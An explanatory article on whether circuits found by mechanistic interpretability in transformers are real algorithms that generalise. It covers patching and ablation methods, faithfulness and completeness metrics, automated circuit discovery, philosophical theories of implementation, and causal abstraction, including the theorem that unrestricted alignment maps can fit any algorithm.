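# Are the circuits found in neural networks real algorithms, and do they generalise?

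## How circuits are found, and three claims made about them

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to work out how trained neural networks compute their outputs. Training produces a network's procedure by adjusting millions or billions of numbers until the outputs are good. Nobody writes or documents that procedure, so researchers have to reconstruct it from the trained network. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) divides this work into three steps: breaking the network into parts, forming hypotheses about what the parts do, and testing those hypotheses.

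A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers say produces a particular behaviour, such as making a verb agree with its subject. Researchers often also say that the circuit carries out an algorithm, a definite sequence of steps that a person could write down. That claim, and any claim that the finding holds for other inputs, tasks or networks, is justified only if the experiments support it.

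### The transformer as a graph

Most of the disputed circuits come from transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer language model takes in text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for how likely that token is to come next.

The model keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token position. The vector starts as a representation of the token, and the model's layers then add to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls these running sums the residual stream and describes the stream as a communication channel that carries information between all the layers but does no processing itself.

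Each layer contains attention heads followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. The heads move information between tokens by reading from the stream at some positions and writing to it at others. Heads in the same layer work independently of one another, and each adds its output to the stream. The MLP block then transforms the vector at each position separately and adds its result too. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector at the last position into logits.

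Since every component adds to the stream, the input to any component is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier components. A researcher can change one term of that sum without changing the others, so it makes sense to draw the model as a graph. The nodes are attention heads and MLP blocks, and an edge from one node to a later one represents the earlier node's term in the later node's input. A circuit is a subgraph of this graph.

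Even small models have large graphs. GPT-2 small, released by OpenAI in 2019 and the model circuit researchers have studied most, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP block, for a total of 156 components. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in the model's graph. There are so many because every component connects to all the later ones, and because each head has three separate inputs. The query and key together determine which positions the head reads from, and the value determines what it copies from them. Researchers can also divide the model into smaller nodes. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses individual neurons inside MLP blocks as nodes, and treats the same neuron at two token positions as two nodes.

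### Patching and ablation

Researchers learn which components matter for a behaviour by changing them and measuring how the model's answer changes. The standard method, activation patching, replaces a component's activation (its output) on one prompt with its activation on another.

A common example is the sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", which a competent model completes with "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification (IOI). They usually measure the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one, here "Mary" minus "John". This cancels anything that raises both logits equally, such as the effect of a component that detects only that some name should come next.

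Patching takes three runs of the model, which *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) labels clean, corrupt and patch. In the clean run, the model processes the original sentence while the researcher's software stores all the activations. The corrupt run uses an altered sentence that lacks the information being studied. For IOI, Hanna and colleagues change the second "John" to a third name such as "Sally", which leaves John and Mary about equally likely as the answer. The patch run repeats one of these runs with a selected activation swapped in from the other, and the model recomputes everything downstream of the swap.

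The swap can go in either direction. Noising tests whether an activation is necessary, by inserting its corrupted version into the clean run and checking whether the preference for "Mary" collapses. Denoising tests whether an activation is sufficient, by inserting its clean version into the corrupted run and checking whether the preference returns.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses an imagined circuit to show that noising and denoising can find different components. In this circuit, components A and B feed a third component, C. Suppose C works only if both A and B supply the right signal. Noising either one breaks the behaviour, so the researcher finds both, but denoising A alone achieves nothing because B is still corrupted. If C instead needs only one of the two, denoising either one restores the behaviour, while noising A alone does no visible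 harm because B still supplies its signal. A researcher who uses only one of the tests can therefore miss real parts of the circuit. Denoising a late component may also restore the behaviour even though a long chain of other components produced it, because the late component's clean activation already contains the results of all the earlier steps.

The components that patching finds also depend on the corrupted prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts finds components that distinguish the two politicians, but misses components that register that the answer should be a country, since those behave alike on both prompts. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced a more selective variant, path patching, to study IOI. Path patching lets the swapped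 activation reach only certain later components, so a researcher can check whether one head affects the output directly or only through another head.

Researchers often aim to remove a component altogether, which is called ablation, but they still have to put something in its place. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro, 2026) lists the three usual substitutes: zeros, the component's average activation over a dataset, or its activation on a different input. The last is called resampling or interchange ablation, and is the same operation as noising.

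Zero is the simplest replacement value, but it is arbitrary. Wang and colleagues point out that later components may rely on an activation's average value as a constant, so setting it to zero can disrupt computations unrelated to the task. Mean ablation keeps this constant and removes what varies between prompts, so the choice of dataset matters. Wang and colleagues average over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names. Averaging over IOI sentences would have preserved the information that one name occurs twice, because that is true of every IOI sentence. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, prefer resampling, citing the argument that both zeros and averages can push a model into states that no real input would produce.

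The same method works on single edges. To test a circuit, Hanna and colleagues feed each component the sum of the earlier components' outputs, using the clean output where the connecting edge is in the circuit and the corrupted output where it is not. If the circuit includes every edge, this is the same as running the ordinary model on the clean prompt, and if it includes none, it is the same as running the model on the corrupted prompt.

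### Scoring a circuit

Once a researcher has a candidate circuit, the obvious test is to ablate everything else and see whether the behaviour survives. Faithfulness is the name for how closely the circuit, on its own in this sense, reproduces what the full model does. A common formula, which appears in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), and which Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, adopt from it, is

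faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(model) − m(empty))

Here m is the chosen measure, usually the logit difference, averaged over the test prompts. The empty circuit is the model with every component ablated. A score of 0 means the circuit does no better than the empty circuit, and 1 means it matches the full model.

Suppose the average logit difference is 4.0 for the full model, 3.1 for the circuit and 1.0 for the empty circuit. The circuit's faithfulness is then (3.1 − 1.0) / (4.0 − 1.0), or 0.70. Some papers use a plain ratio instead. *Sparse Transformer* (2026), for example, divides the probability that the circuit gives the right token by the probability that the full model gives it. Applied to the logit differences above, a plain ratio gives 3.1 / 4.0, or about 0.78. The ratio is higher because it doesn't subtract the empty circuit's score. If the empty circuit had scored 2.8,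 the ratio would still be 0.78, but the formula with the baseline would give 0.25. Wang and colleagues use the absolute gap between model and circuit, which is 0.9 in this example. Scores from different papers are comparable only if both the formula and the ablation method match. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) reports that small changes of method can shift the score considerably.

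The faithfulness score exceeds 1 when the circuit outperforms the full model and drops below 0 when the circuit does worse than the empty baseline (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026, *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*). A circuit can outperform the full model by leaving out components that push the model away from the right answer. Whether a score above 1 counts as a fault depends on the purpose of the search. Mueller and colleagues distinguish finding components that help performance from finding all components that affect it, whether they help or hurt. For each discovery method, they plot faithfulness against circuit size, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. They use the area under this curve to measure how well the method finds helpful components. To measure how well it finds all components that affect performance, they use the area between the curve and the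 line at 1, which penalises scores above 1 as much as scores below it.

The choice of measure matters too. A logit difference can improve because the right answer's logit rises or because the wrong answer's falls, and Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a patch that damages the model may lower the wrong answer's logit and so look like a success. One alternative is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the model's probabilities for all possible next tokens with the circuit's. It equals zero only if all the probabilities match, so it also picks up many differences that have nothing to do with the task.

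Tests of a circuit also differ in which connections they keep active. Bayat Makou and colleagues distinguish edge-level evaluation, which keeps only the connections that the discovery method selected, from source-level evaluation, which keeps every outgoing connection of any component where a selected connection starts. Source-level evaluation is the easier test because it leaves more of the model running.

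A circuit can be perfectly faithful and still omit components that the model uses for the task. Wang and colleagues imagine a model with two identical sub-circuits running in parallel, either of which suffices for the task. A researcher who finds only one of them will measure full faithfulness. Wang and colleagues therefore add a second criterion, completeness, which requires the circuit and the full model to remain similar when the same components are knocked out of both. Formally, for every subset K of the circuit C, the gap |m(C without K) − m(model without K)| should be small. In the imagined model, if K is the whole sub-circuit that the researcher found, the gap is large, because the circuit has no components left while the model can still use its other copy. Checking every subset is infeasible, since a circuit of 30 components has more than a billion, so Wang and colleagues test random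 subsets, whole groups of similar heads, and subsets chosen by a greedy search to maximise the gap.

Other papers use the word completeness for a simpler test. Arora and colleagues ablate the circuit itself, leave the rest of the model running, and put the result through the same formula as before:

completeness = (m(model without circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(model) − m(empty))

The ideal value is 0, so lower is better, which isn't obvious from the name. If the model in the invented case still had a logit difference of 1.3 without its circuit, the score would be 0.10. Apart from the scaling, this is Wang and colleagues' test applied to only one subset, where K is the entire circuit. It will detect a spare copy of the whole circuit, but it provides little evidence about spare copies of individual parts.

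Minimality is the opposite requirement, that a circuit contain no unnecessary components. Removing components one at a time is not enough to check this, because in the model with two copies, no component would seem to matter when the other copy always takes over. Wang and colleagues therefore ask, for each component, whether there is some set of other components whose removal makes this one important. Once the second copy is removed, every component of the first becomes indispensable. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes a less demanding check, in which researchers ablate components of the circuit at random and look for a change in behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda note that researchers typically test only whether the set they found is sufficient, and don't claim that it is the smallest.

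### How automated methods choose edges

In the early studies, researchers found circuits by hand, following a routine that Conmy and colleagues describe. A researcher chooses a behaviour, a set of prompts that brings it out and a measure of success, and decides how finely to divide the model. The researcher then patches repeatedly to remove the parts the behaviour does not depend on. Later methods automate the patching and differ mainly in how they decide which edges to keep.

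ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), which Conmy and colleagues introduced, starts at the output and works back towards the input. At each component, it substitutes the corrupted activation on one incoming edge at a time and measures how much this increases the KL divergence between the circuit's output and the full model's. If the increase is below a threshold, ACDC permanently deletes the edge. Each check requires a run of the model, and the order can matter because each deletion changes the circuit in which later edges are tested.

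Edge attribution patching, or EAP, avoids the separate runs. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimate the effect of patching every edge from just two forward passes and one backward pass, the calculation that yields gradients. A gradient gives the rate at which the measure changes when an activation changes slightly. EAP multiplies it by the change that patching would make:

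estimated effect of an edge = (z′ − z) · gradient at the receiving component's input

The method then keeps the edges whose estimates are largest in absolute value. The estimate assumes that the measure changes linearly with the activation. If the response is flat near the clean activation and steep further along, EAP will give an important edge a score near zero. Hanna and colleagues address this with EAP-IG (IG stands for integrated gradients). It averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted input and the clean one (five in their experiments), so a flat stretch at one end no longer determines the score.

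Learned-mask methods find a circuit by training. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) proposes Edge Pruning, which gives every edge a mask value between 0 and 1 that blends its clean activation with its corrupted one. Gradient descent adjusts all the mask values together while the model's weights stay fixed. The training objective keeps the output close to the full model's and includes a penalty that pushes for fewer edges. At the end, the method rounds each mask value to 0 or 1. Because it adjusts the values together, Edge Pruning can account for how one edge's importance depends on which others are present, which EAP cannot do because it estimates each edge separately.

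With any of these methods, the researcher influences the circuit's size by choosing the threshold, the number of edges to keep or the strength of the penalty. Rai and colleagues describe a common practice of averaging each edge's score over all the prompts, then taking the smallest set of top-ranked edges that reaches a target faithfulness, generally 80% or more. Averaging is based on the assumption that the model handles all the prompts in the same way, and the procedure returns a single circuit even if that assumption is false.

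### Three claims

Suppose a researcher runs one of these methods on several hundred IOI prompts, all built like the sentence about John and Mary, and finds a small set of attention heads with a faithfulness of 0.95. The researcher could make any of three claims, each stronger than the last.

The localisation claim is that these heads matter for choosing "Mary" over "John" on prompts like those tested. Patching directly supplies the evidence this claim needs: noising and denoising effects, high faithfulness on prompts not used in the search, and completeness tests to look for backups. The claim does not cover what the heads compute. Conmy and colleagues treat interpreting the components as a separate step after finding the circuit, and their algorithm does not include it.

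The algorithm claim is that the heads carry out a stated sequence of steps. For the IOI circuit, Wang and colleagues propose three: find all the names, remove any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Another procedure would work equally well on their prompts: identify the person who is giving and output the other person. In every prompt they used, the giver is also the person whose name occurs twice, so both procedures output the same name. The heads could be carrying out either one with the same faithfulness of 0.95. The procedures give different results on a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary was thirsty, so John gave a drink to". Both names occur twice, so removing repeated names leaves none, while the rule about the giver still outputs "Mary".

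Testing the model on such sentences helps, but outputs alone do not show which intermediate results the model computes. Stronger evidence comes from changing an intermediate result and checking that the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Mueller and colleagues' standard is that a variable in the algorithm describes a component's role faithfully if intervening on the variable has the same effect as intervening on the component. Suppose the researcher believes that a certain head carries the identity of the repeated name. Patching that head with its activation from a sentence in which Mary gives the drink cannot rule out the rival procedure, because Mary is both the repeated name and the giver there, so both accounts predict that the answer flips to "John". A better test takes the activation from a sentence in which Mary's name occurs twice and Sally does the giving. If the head carries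 the repeated name, the patched model should rule out Mary and answer "John". If it carries the giver, the patched model should rule out Sally, which gives no basis for choosing between John and Mary. A claim about an algorithm needs interventions like this one, where the rival accounts predict different results, for each step.

The generalisation claim is that the circuit or the algorithm also holds for other prompts, tasks or models. It does not follow from the algorithm claim. The heads might strike out repeated names as proposed when the sentence has two people and an active verb, but the model might use quite different components for three people or a passive sentence. Heimersheim and Nanda state that patching results support claims only about the prompts tested. Researchers can also make a generalisation claim about a circuit without proposing an algorithm, in which case it extends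 only the localisation claim.

The direct evidence that a circuit generalises is a transfer test, in which researchers find the circuit on one set of prompts and measure its faithfulness on another. They should test both directions, because a circuit for three-person sentences may contain everything that two-person sentences require, while the reverse fails. Researchers also compare circuits by edge overlap, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that occur in either. Two circuits of 100 edges with 60 in common have an overlap of 60 / 140, or about 0.43. Overlap doesn't show whether one circuit can perform the other's task, so a claim of generalisation still needs a transfer test. Neither measure applies directly between two different models, because the heads of one model have no fixed counterparts in the other. Researchers have to match components by role, which first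 requires evidence for those roles in both models.

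## Theory: what it takes for a network to carry out an algorithm

To say that a network carries out an algorithm is to link its multiplications and additions to a procedure described in terms such as "repeated name" or "equal pair". Philosophers call this link implementation. They were arguing about it decades before researchers began looking for algorithms in transformers, because the most natural definition lets almost anything implement almost any computation. The same problem has since reappeared in interpretability research as a theorem about neural networks.

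### The rock and the wall

On the natural definition, a physical system implements a computation if some mapping from the system's states to the computation's states makes the changes in one match the steps of the other. Hilary Putnam criticised this definition in an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), and Chalmers (1996) goes through his argument in detail in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* The argument can be applied to a rock between 12:00 and 12:07 and an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B. Putnam argues that the rock's exact physical state never repeats, because radiation from its surroundings keeps changing it. So one can label every state the rock passes through in the odd-numbered minutes "A" and the rest "B". Under this mapping the rock goes through the sequence ABABABA, as the automaton requires. The same construction works for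 any automaton that takes no input.

Searle (2002) makes a similar claim in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, first published in 1990. He argues that some pattern of molecule movements in the wall behind him has the same structure as the word processor Wordstar, so the wall is running Wordstar on the textbook definition of computation.

Chalmers answers that matching a record of what happened isn't enough to implement an automaton. If the system were in a state labelled A, it would have to move to one labelled B, however it had reached A and even if its surroundings had been slightly different. The rock isn't guaranteed to do this. It must also have states that would follow the automaton's unused rules, such as one leading from C to D when C never came up, and Putnam's labelling doesn't provide any.

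This causal requirement rules out the rock, but Chalmers shows that it is still too weak for some automata. For example, one machine might output zero for every number it receives, while another works out whether the number is prime and then outputs zero either way. The second does far more computation, but their outputs are always the same. We can add to the first machine a dial that stays wherever someone sets it and an "input memory", a part that enters a different state for every possible sequence of inputs. Because each memory state corresponds to one input history, we can label it with the state the prime tester would have reached after that history. All the required "what if" statements are then true, so the first machine counts as a prime tester even though it never checks whether a number is prime.

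Chalmers argues that the problem arises because the states of these automata have no parts. He proposes instead the combinatorial state automaton, whose state is a list of components, each with its own rule for changing. To implement one, a system must have a separate physical region for each component, and the regions must affect one another as the rules prescribe. Very few systems meet that condition for a complex automaton. Shagrir (2012) argues in *Computation, implementation, cognition* that a weaker problem remains under such stricter theories: the laws of nature still allow one system to implement several different complex automata at once.

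Searle would not accept a causal repair. He grants that it could probably stop every wall from counting as running Wordstar, but holds that physics alone doesn't make a voltage a 0 or a 1, because an observer has to treat it that way. This objection has less force for neural networks than it first appears to, because once a researcher has fixed a mapping, experiments can settle whether interventions on the network have the effects that the algorithm predicts. But the researcher still chooses the mapping, and the modern dispute is about that choice.

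### Implementation as causal abstraction

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give the causal answer a precise form. They treat both the network and the algorithm as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from other variables, and an intervention overrides one or more of the rules, for instance by holding a variable at a fixed value. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if interventions on the two have matching effects:

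τ(Run(network after intervention i)) = Run(algorithm after intervention ω(i))

Here τ translates the network's activations into values of the algorithm's variables, and ω translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. Intervening on the network, running it and translating the result must give the same values as translating the intervention and running the algorithm under it.

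*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that this equation does not show where in the network each of the algorithm's variables is. That requires a constructive abstraction, in which researchers divide the network's variables into non-overlapping groups, one for each variable of the algorithm and one for leftovers, and specify how the value of each algorithm variable is determined by the values in its group. This comes close to Chalmers's demand for separate regions.

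Geiger and colleagues illustrate the definition with a task from animal psychology. The subject sees two pairs of objects and should answer "yes" if both pairs contain matching objects or both contain different ones. An obvious algorithm uses two intermediate variables. B1 records whether the first two objects match, B2 records whether the last two match, and the answer is "yes" if B1 and B2 are equal.

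They then build a small network by hand that implements it. The inputs x1 to x4 are each 0 or 1. The first hidden layer has four units:

h1 = max(0, x1 − x2), h2 = max(0, x2 − x1), h3 = max(0, x3 − x4), h4 = max(0, x4 − x3)

If the first two inputs match, h1 and h2 are both 0. If they differ, one of the two is 1. So B1 corresponds to the group h1 and h2, and has the value "match" when the two units are equal. B2 corresponds to h3 and h4 in the same way. Write p for h1 + h2 and q for h3 + h4. The second hidden layer computes max(0, p − q), max(0, q − p), p and q, and the output unit adds the first two and subtracts 0.99 times each of the others, again with a floor of zero:

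output = max(0, |p − q| − 0.99(p + q))

An output of 0 means "yes" and anything above 0 means "no". The four units in the second layer don't correspond to any variable in the algorithm. The table shows the network on two inputs, and then on the first input again after an intervention.

| Case | h1, h2, h3, h4 | Output | Network's answer | Algorithm's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1, 0, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.01 | no | no |
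| Input 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0 | yes | yes |
| Input 1, 0, 1, 1, with B1 set to "match" | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | yes | yes |

In the last row, the inputs still differ in the first pair, but the researcher has overwritten h1 and h2 with the values they would have had if the pair had matched. If the network carries out the algorithm, the answer should change from "no" to "yes", and it does. If the network had computed the answer directly from the inputs, without separately storing the result of the first comparison, the researcher would have had no stored result to overwrite.

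Both h1 and h2 have to be set to 0. Setting both to 1 would also make them equal, but then p is 2, the output is 2 − 1.98 = 0.02, and the network's answer is "no" where the algorithm's is "yes". No input produces the combination 1 and 1, so the mapping doesn't have to cover it. Interchange interventions, which are the same operation as activation patching, avoid such combinations within a group because they insert only values that the group has on some real input. A successful test therefore supports the algorithm for such values but doesn't show what the network would do with others.

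### Finding variables that are spread across neurons

Trained networks rarely keep their variables in separate groups of neurons. Geiger and colleagues report that a network trained on the two-pairs task had no constructive abstraction of this direct sort. They did find the middle variables after rotating a hidden layer, which changes the axes so that each new coordinate is a weighted mixture of neurons.

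For this reason, they allow a translation before the grouping. A translation re-expresses the network's variables in new coordinates and can be undone exactly. By their definition, a network implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of some admissible translation of the network. They do not specify which translations are admissible.

Interpretability researchers call the translation an alignment map because, together with the grouping, it specifies which part of a layer's activations stands for which variable. The usual way to find one is distributed alignment search (DAS). To test whether a layer contains B1, a researcher decides how many coordinates B1 may occupy, then picks a base input whose first pair differs and a source input whose first pair matches. The network processes both inputs. DAS rotates the layer's activations for each, copies the coordinates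 assigned to B1 from the source into the base, reverses the rotation and lets the network finish its run. The target answer is the one the algorithm gives when it runs on the base input with B1 taken from the source. Over many pairs of base and source inputs, gradient descent adjusts the rotation to bring the network's answers closer to the algorithm's, while the network's weights stay fixed.

The score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of swaps on held-out examples after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), a study of how Llama models reason about cyclic concepts, describes the rotation as a learned orthogonal matrix that picks out a low-dimensional subspace of the activation vector.

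DAS is restricted to rotations, so it can find a variable spread over hundreds of neurons only if the variable occupies a flat subspace that can be swapped independently of the rest. Geiger and colleagues mention small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, in which a vector's direction stores which symbol occurred and its order of magnitude stores the position. When a symbol occurs twice, both occurrences lie along the same line, so no rotation can separate them. DAS would give these networks a low score even though they store and use the information. A low score can therefore mean either that the variable is absent or that the network encodes it in some other way.

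We have reason to expect transformers to encode information linearly. Attention heads and MLP blocks start by multiplying what they read from the residual stream by a matrix, so later components can easily use information in a linear form. Geiger and colleagues know of no causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model, although some features need several dimensions at once. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) are less confident in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. They cite findings that language models place the days of the week on a circle and numbers on a helix, and argue that a non-linear network need not store its variables linearly. If they are right, the obvious remedy is to let DAS search for more flexible maps.

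### With an unrestricted map, every algorithm fits

Geiger and colleagues themselves give an example of what can go wrong, in which a circuit for the two pairs has two middle variables, D1 and D2. D1 records whether the first pair matches, but the rest of the circuit doesn't use it. D2 computes the final answer from all four inputs in one step, and the output copies D2. This circuit never compares the last two objects separately. Yet D1 and D2 are equal exactly when the last two objects match, so a translation can define B2 as "D1 equals D2". The circuit then counts as an implementation of the original algorithm.

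The interventions look strange, however. To set B1 to "match" in this circuit, the researcher has to hold D1 at 1 and replace D2's rule with one that compares only the last two inputs, so the intervention adds a comparison that the circuit never made.

Sutter and colleagues prove that something like this is always possible. Their theorem concerns a network and any algorithm for the task that the network performs, and it needs five assumptions:

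- The possible inputs are countable. This holds for text and for digital images.
- Every layer keeps different inputs apart, so that no two inputs produce the same activations.
- From every layer, each possible answer is reachable, in the sense that some setting of that layer's activations would make the network give it.
- The network is deep and wide enough for the algorithm's variables to fit into its layers in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
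- The network solves the task.

Under these conditions, some alignment map makes the algorithm a causal abstraction of the network for all interventions built from values that real inputs produce. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights satisfy the second assumption with probability 1, if one ignores rounding. The third can fail in principle, because some language models cannot produce every token in their vocabulary.

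The proof builds the map layer by layer. It first recodes every activation that can occur so that each coordinate alone identifies the whole activation. This is possible because only countably many activations can occur, while a coordinate can take uncountably many values. The coordinate assigned to B1 then determines whether the first pair matches, along with every other fact about the input.

Swapping that coordinate between two inputs usually creates a code that no ordinary run produces. The map must turn this code back into an activation, and so far nothing restricts which one. The proof maps it to an unused activation from which the network will give the answer the algorithm predicts. Such activations exist by the third assumption, and there are enough for every swap to have its own. In effect, the map back to the network is a table with the algorithm's answers already filled in. The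 network contributes only a record of its input and the ability to produce any answer.

This is close to Chalmers's result about the machine that only outputs zero. A layer that gives every input a different state is an input memory, and anyone free to label those states in any way can read any computation into it. Chalmers avoided this problem by requiring each component of the state to have its own physical region. An alignment map drops that requirement, since it may spread each variable over the whole layer, so the problem returns unless the map is restricted in some other way.

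### How far the problem arises in practice

The theorem proves that such a map exists, but not that anyone could find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore ran DAS with three kinds of map: one that leaves the neurons as they are, a rotation, and a non-linear map made from a reversible neural network of adjustable size.

The first experiment used a small three-layer network trained on the task of the two pairs, with each object represented by four real numbers. With rotations, accuracy for the algorithm with B1 and B2 was high in the early layers and fell substantially in the third. Researchers would normally take this pattern as evidence about where the network makes the comparisons. With the non-linear map, accuracy was almost perfect in every layer, so the pattern disappeared. With the most complex map, accuracy also exceeded 80% on untrained networks with random weights.

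The second task was indirect object identification, on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The algorithm had one middle variable, the order of the names. In "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the second person named is the giver, so the answer is the first, "Juana". If a swap flips this variable, the algorithm answers "Kristi". Non-linear maps reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on randomly initialised models. They also aligned the algorithm with the trained models of 31 million and 70 million parameters, which cannot do the task, though less accurately than before those models were trained.

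The map could be simpler later in training. The model with 410 million parameters began to learn the task around step 3,000. An eight-layer non-linear map was nearly perfect at every stage, from random weights to the end of training. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only later. Rotations came close to perfect only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's performance.

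The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, so it doesn't cover the results for random networks. Those results also don't satisfy the definition of causal abstraction, which includes the case of no intervention. If a researcher applies an alignment map and then undoes it without a swap in between, the activation is unchanged, and the random model answers the original question as badly as before. Interchange intervention accuracy doesn't reflect this failure because it counts only runs with a swap, where the map itself can produce the right answer. A simple check that the unmodified network can do the task would detect this part of the problem, but it wouldn't help with a trained network that does the task by some other method, which is the case that matters for algorithm claims.

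All three kinds of map failed on one algorithm, which copies the first object into a middle variable and then computes the answer in one step. Accuracy stayed near 50% on a yes-or-no task. Sutter and colleagues traced this to the limited capacity of their non-linear map. When they trained it on 1,000 examples instead of 1,280,000, it matched more than 99% of those 1,000. The hidden layers kept different inputs separate, as the theorem requires, but inputs with the same answer lay so close together that a map would need great precision to distinguish them.

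### Do the replies succeed?

Geiger and colleagues discuss the theorem and mostly accept it. They keep their definition as a minimal notion of implementation and agree that, if translations are unrestricted, every network that meets the assumptions implements every algorithm for its task. But they argue that a statement that a network implements an algorithm can be true without explaining anything.

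Geiger and colleagues' first argument for keeping the minimal notion is that it gives researchers control. With any alignment map, however contorted, a researcher can work out how to change the network so that it behaves as the algorithm would after a given intervention. The interventions are also modular, in that the researcher can change one variable without changing the others. This is correct, but the theorem's construction achieves that control by building the answers into the map. A researcher who has to work out the algorithm's answer for every possible swap to construct the map learns nothing when the network then agrees with the algorithm. Geiger and colleagues also remark that Sutter's team had great difficulty finding the required maps in practice. That was true of the algorithm that copies the first object, but not of the name-order algorithm, which fitted even random models.

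The second, more persuasive argument is about prediction. People almost always want an explanation to cover more than the behaviour they have already recorded. Suppose a child solves the two-pairs task with shapes and faces. If the child does this by comparing the items in each pair and then comparing the results, the same method should work for pairs of arrows, provided the child can tell up from down. An algorithm supports such a prediction only if its variables correspond to something the system uses, so that a new kind of input sets them to the right values. A contorted map gives no reason to expect this. Geiger and colleagues cite 2025 experiments by Huang and colleagues, in which variables located with linear maps helped predict whether a model would answer correctly on altered versions of a task.

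A result from Sutter and colleagues supports this reply. They trained an alignment map for indirect object identification on one set of names, and its accuracy was low on sentences with different names. The algorithm treats all names the same way, so a map that had found the model's own order variable should have worked on the new names too.

The experiments with random networks, however, show that generalisation alone is not a sufficient test. The accuracy of over 80% on the task of the two pairs was on held-out examples. The objects in that task are vectors of random real numbers, so the test objects were new to the map, and the networks had no comparison of their own. The map had presumably learned to compare vectors itself, and a map that has learned the task will generalise even if the network doesn't carry out the algorithm. Researchers can check for this by testing the same kind of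 map on an untrained copy of the network. If it does as well there, its success on the trained network is no evidence about what training produced.

By that standard, the results for the Pythia model with 410 million parameters favour linear maps. The eight-layer map did equally well before and after training, while rotations did well only once the model could do the task. Sutter and colleagues lean towards this reading but say they cannot justify it formally. They add that rotations sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so even a linear map may perform part of the task itself. Others have found that swapping a linear subspace can change the output through a pathway the model does not normally use.

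Another response is to write the restriction into the definition. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) accepts that several alignment maps can fit the same pair of models, but its definition of a representation requires linear maps that cannot stretch any vector. A table of stored answers like the theorem's does not satisfy this condition. However, the condition helps only if the network encodes its variables linearly, which causal abstraction alone cannot establish. If a translation between coordinates can be undone exactly, all the interventions still agree, so their agreement gives no reason to prefer one set of coordinates to another.

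Real networks also seldom match an algorithm perfectly. Suppose a network compares pairs as proposed but gets one input wrong. A more complicated algorithm that includes this mistake would fit better, and on the strict definition the network implements that algorithm. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the simpler algorithm may still be the better explanation, for example because it predicts more about new inputs or because further training would correct the mistake. This is a reasonable way to choose between explanations, but it again relies on evidence beyond the original interventions.

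Together, the replies support a more limited use of causal abstraction. High interchange intervention accuracy is evidence for an algorithm claim if the alignment map is simple, the same method fails on an untrained network, and the map still works on inputs that differ only in ways the algorithm ignores. The claim therefore depends partly on generalisation. For example, to claim that a model tracks the order of names, a researcher must at least test the map on new names, even if they aren't interested in longer or passive sentences.

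### What different kinds of evidence permit

In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use causal inference to examine the same gap between experiment and claim. They use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of three kinds of question: which things occur together, what happens on average after an intervention, and what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Evidence that answers one kind of question is not enough on its own to answer the next.

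The main example is refusal, where a language model declines a harmful request. If the activations in some layer predict whether the model will refuse, we can read refusal off that layer. This doesn't show that the layer produces refusal, because an earlier layer might influence both the activations and the answer.

If a researcher replaces those activations and the model refuses more often, the intervention affects refusal under the conditions tested. This result does not show that the researcher has found the only mechanism for refusal, or that the effect will persist with new kinds of jailbreak (prompts written to get around a model's refusals). A counterfactual question is about a single case, such as which change to the activations would have made the model refuse a particular prompt that got a harmful answer. The answer applies to that run, and extending it to other prompts requires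 a model of how the mechanism works.

Joshi and colleagues apply this to activation patching. A patching study usually reports an average over many prompts. If patching a head lowers the logit difference by 2 on average, it might lower it by 4 on half of the prompts and have no effect on the other half, where another component produces the logit difference instead. The average supports the claim that the head matters for the set of prompts, but not that it is necessary on each one. Joshi and colleagues recommend testing both noising and denoising as a practical step towards closing the gap between these two claims.

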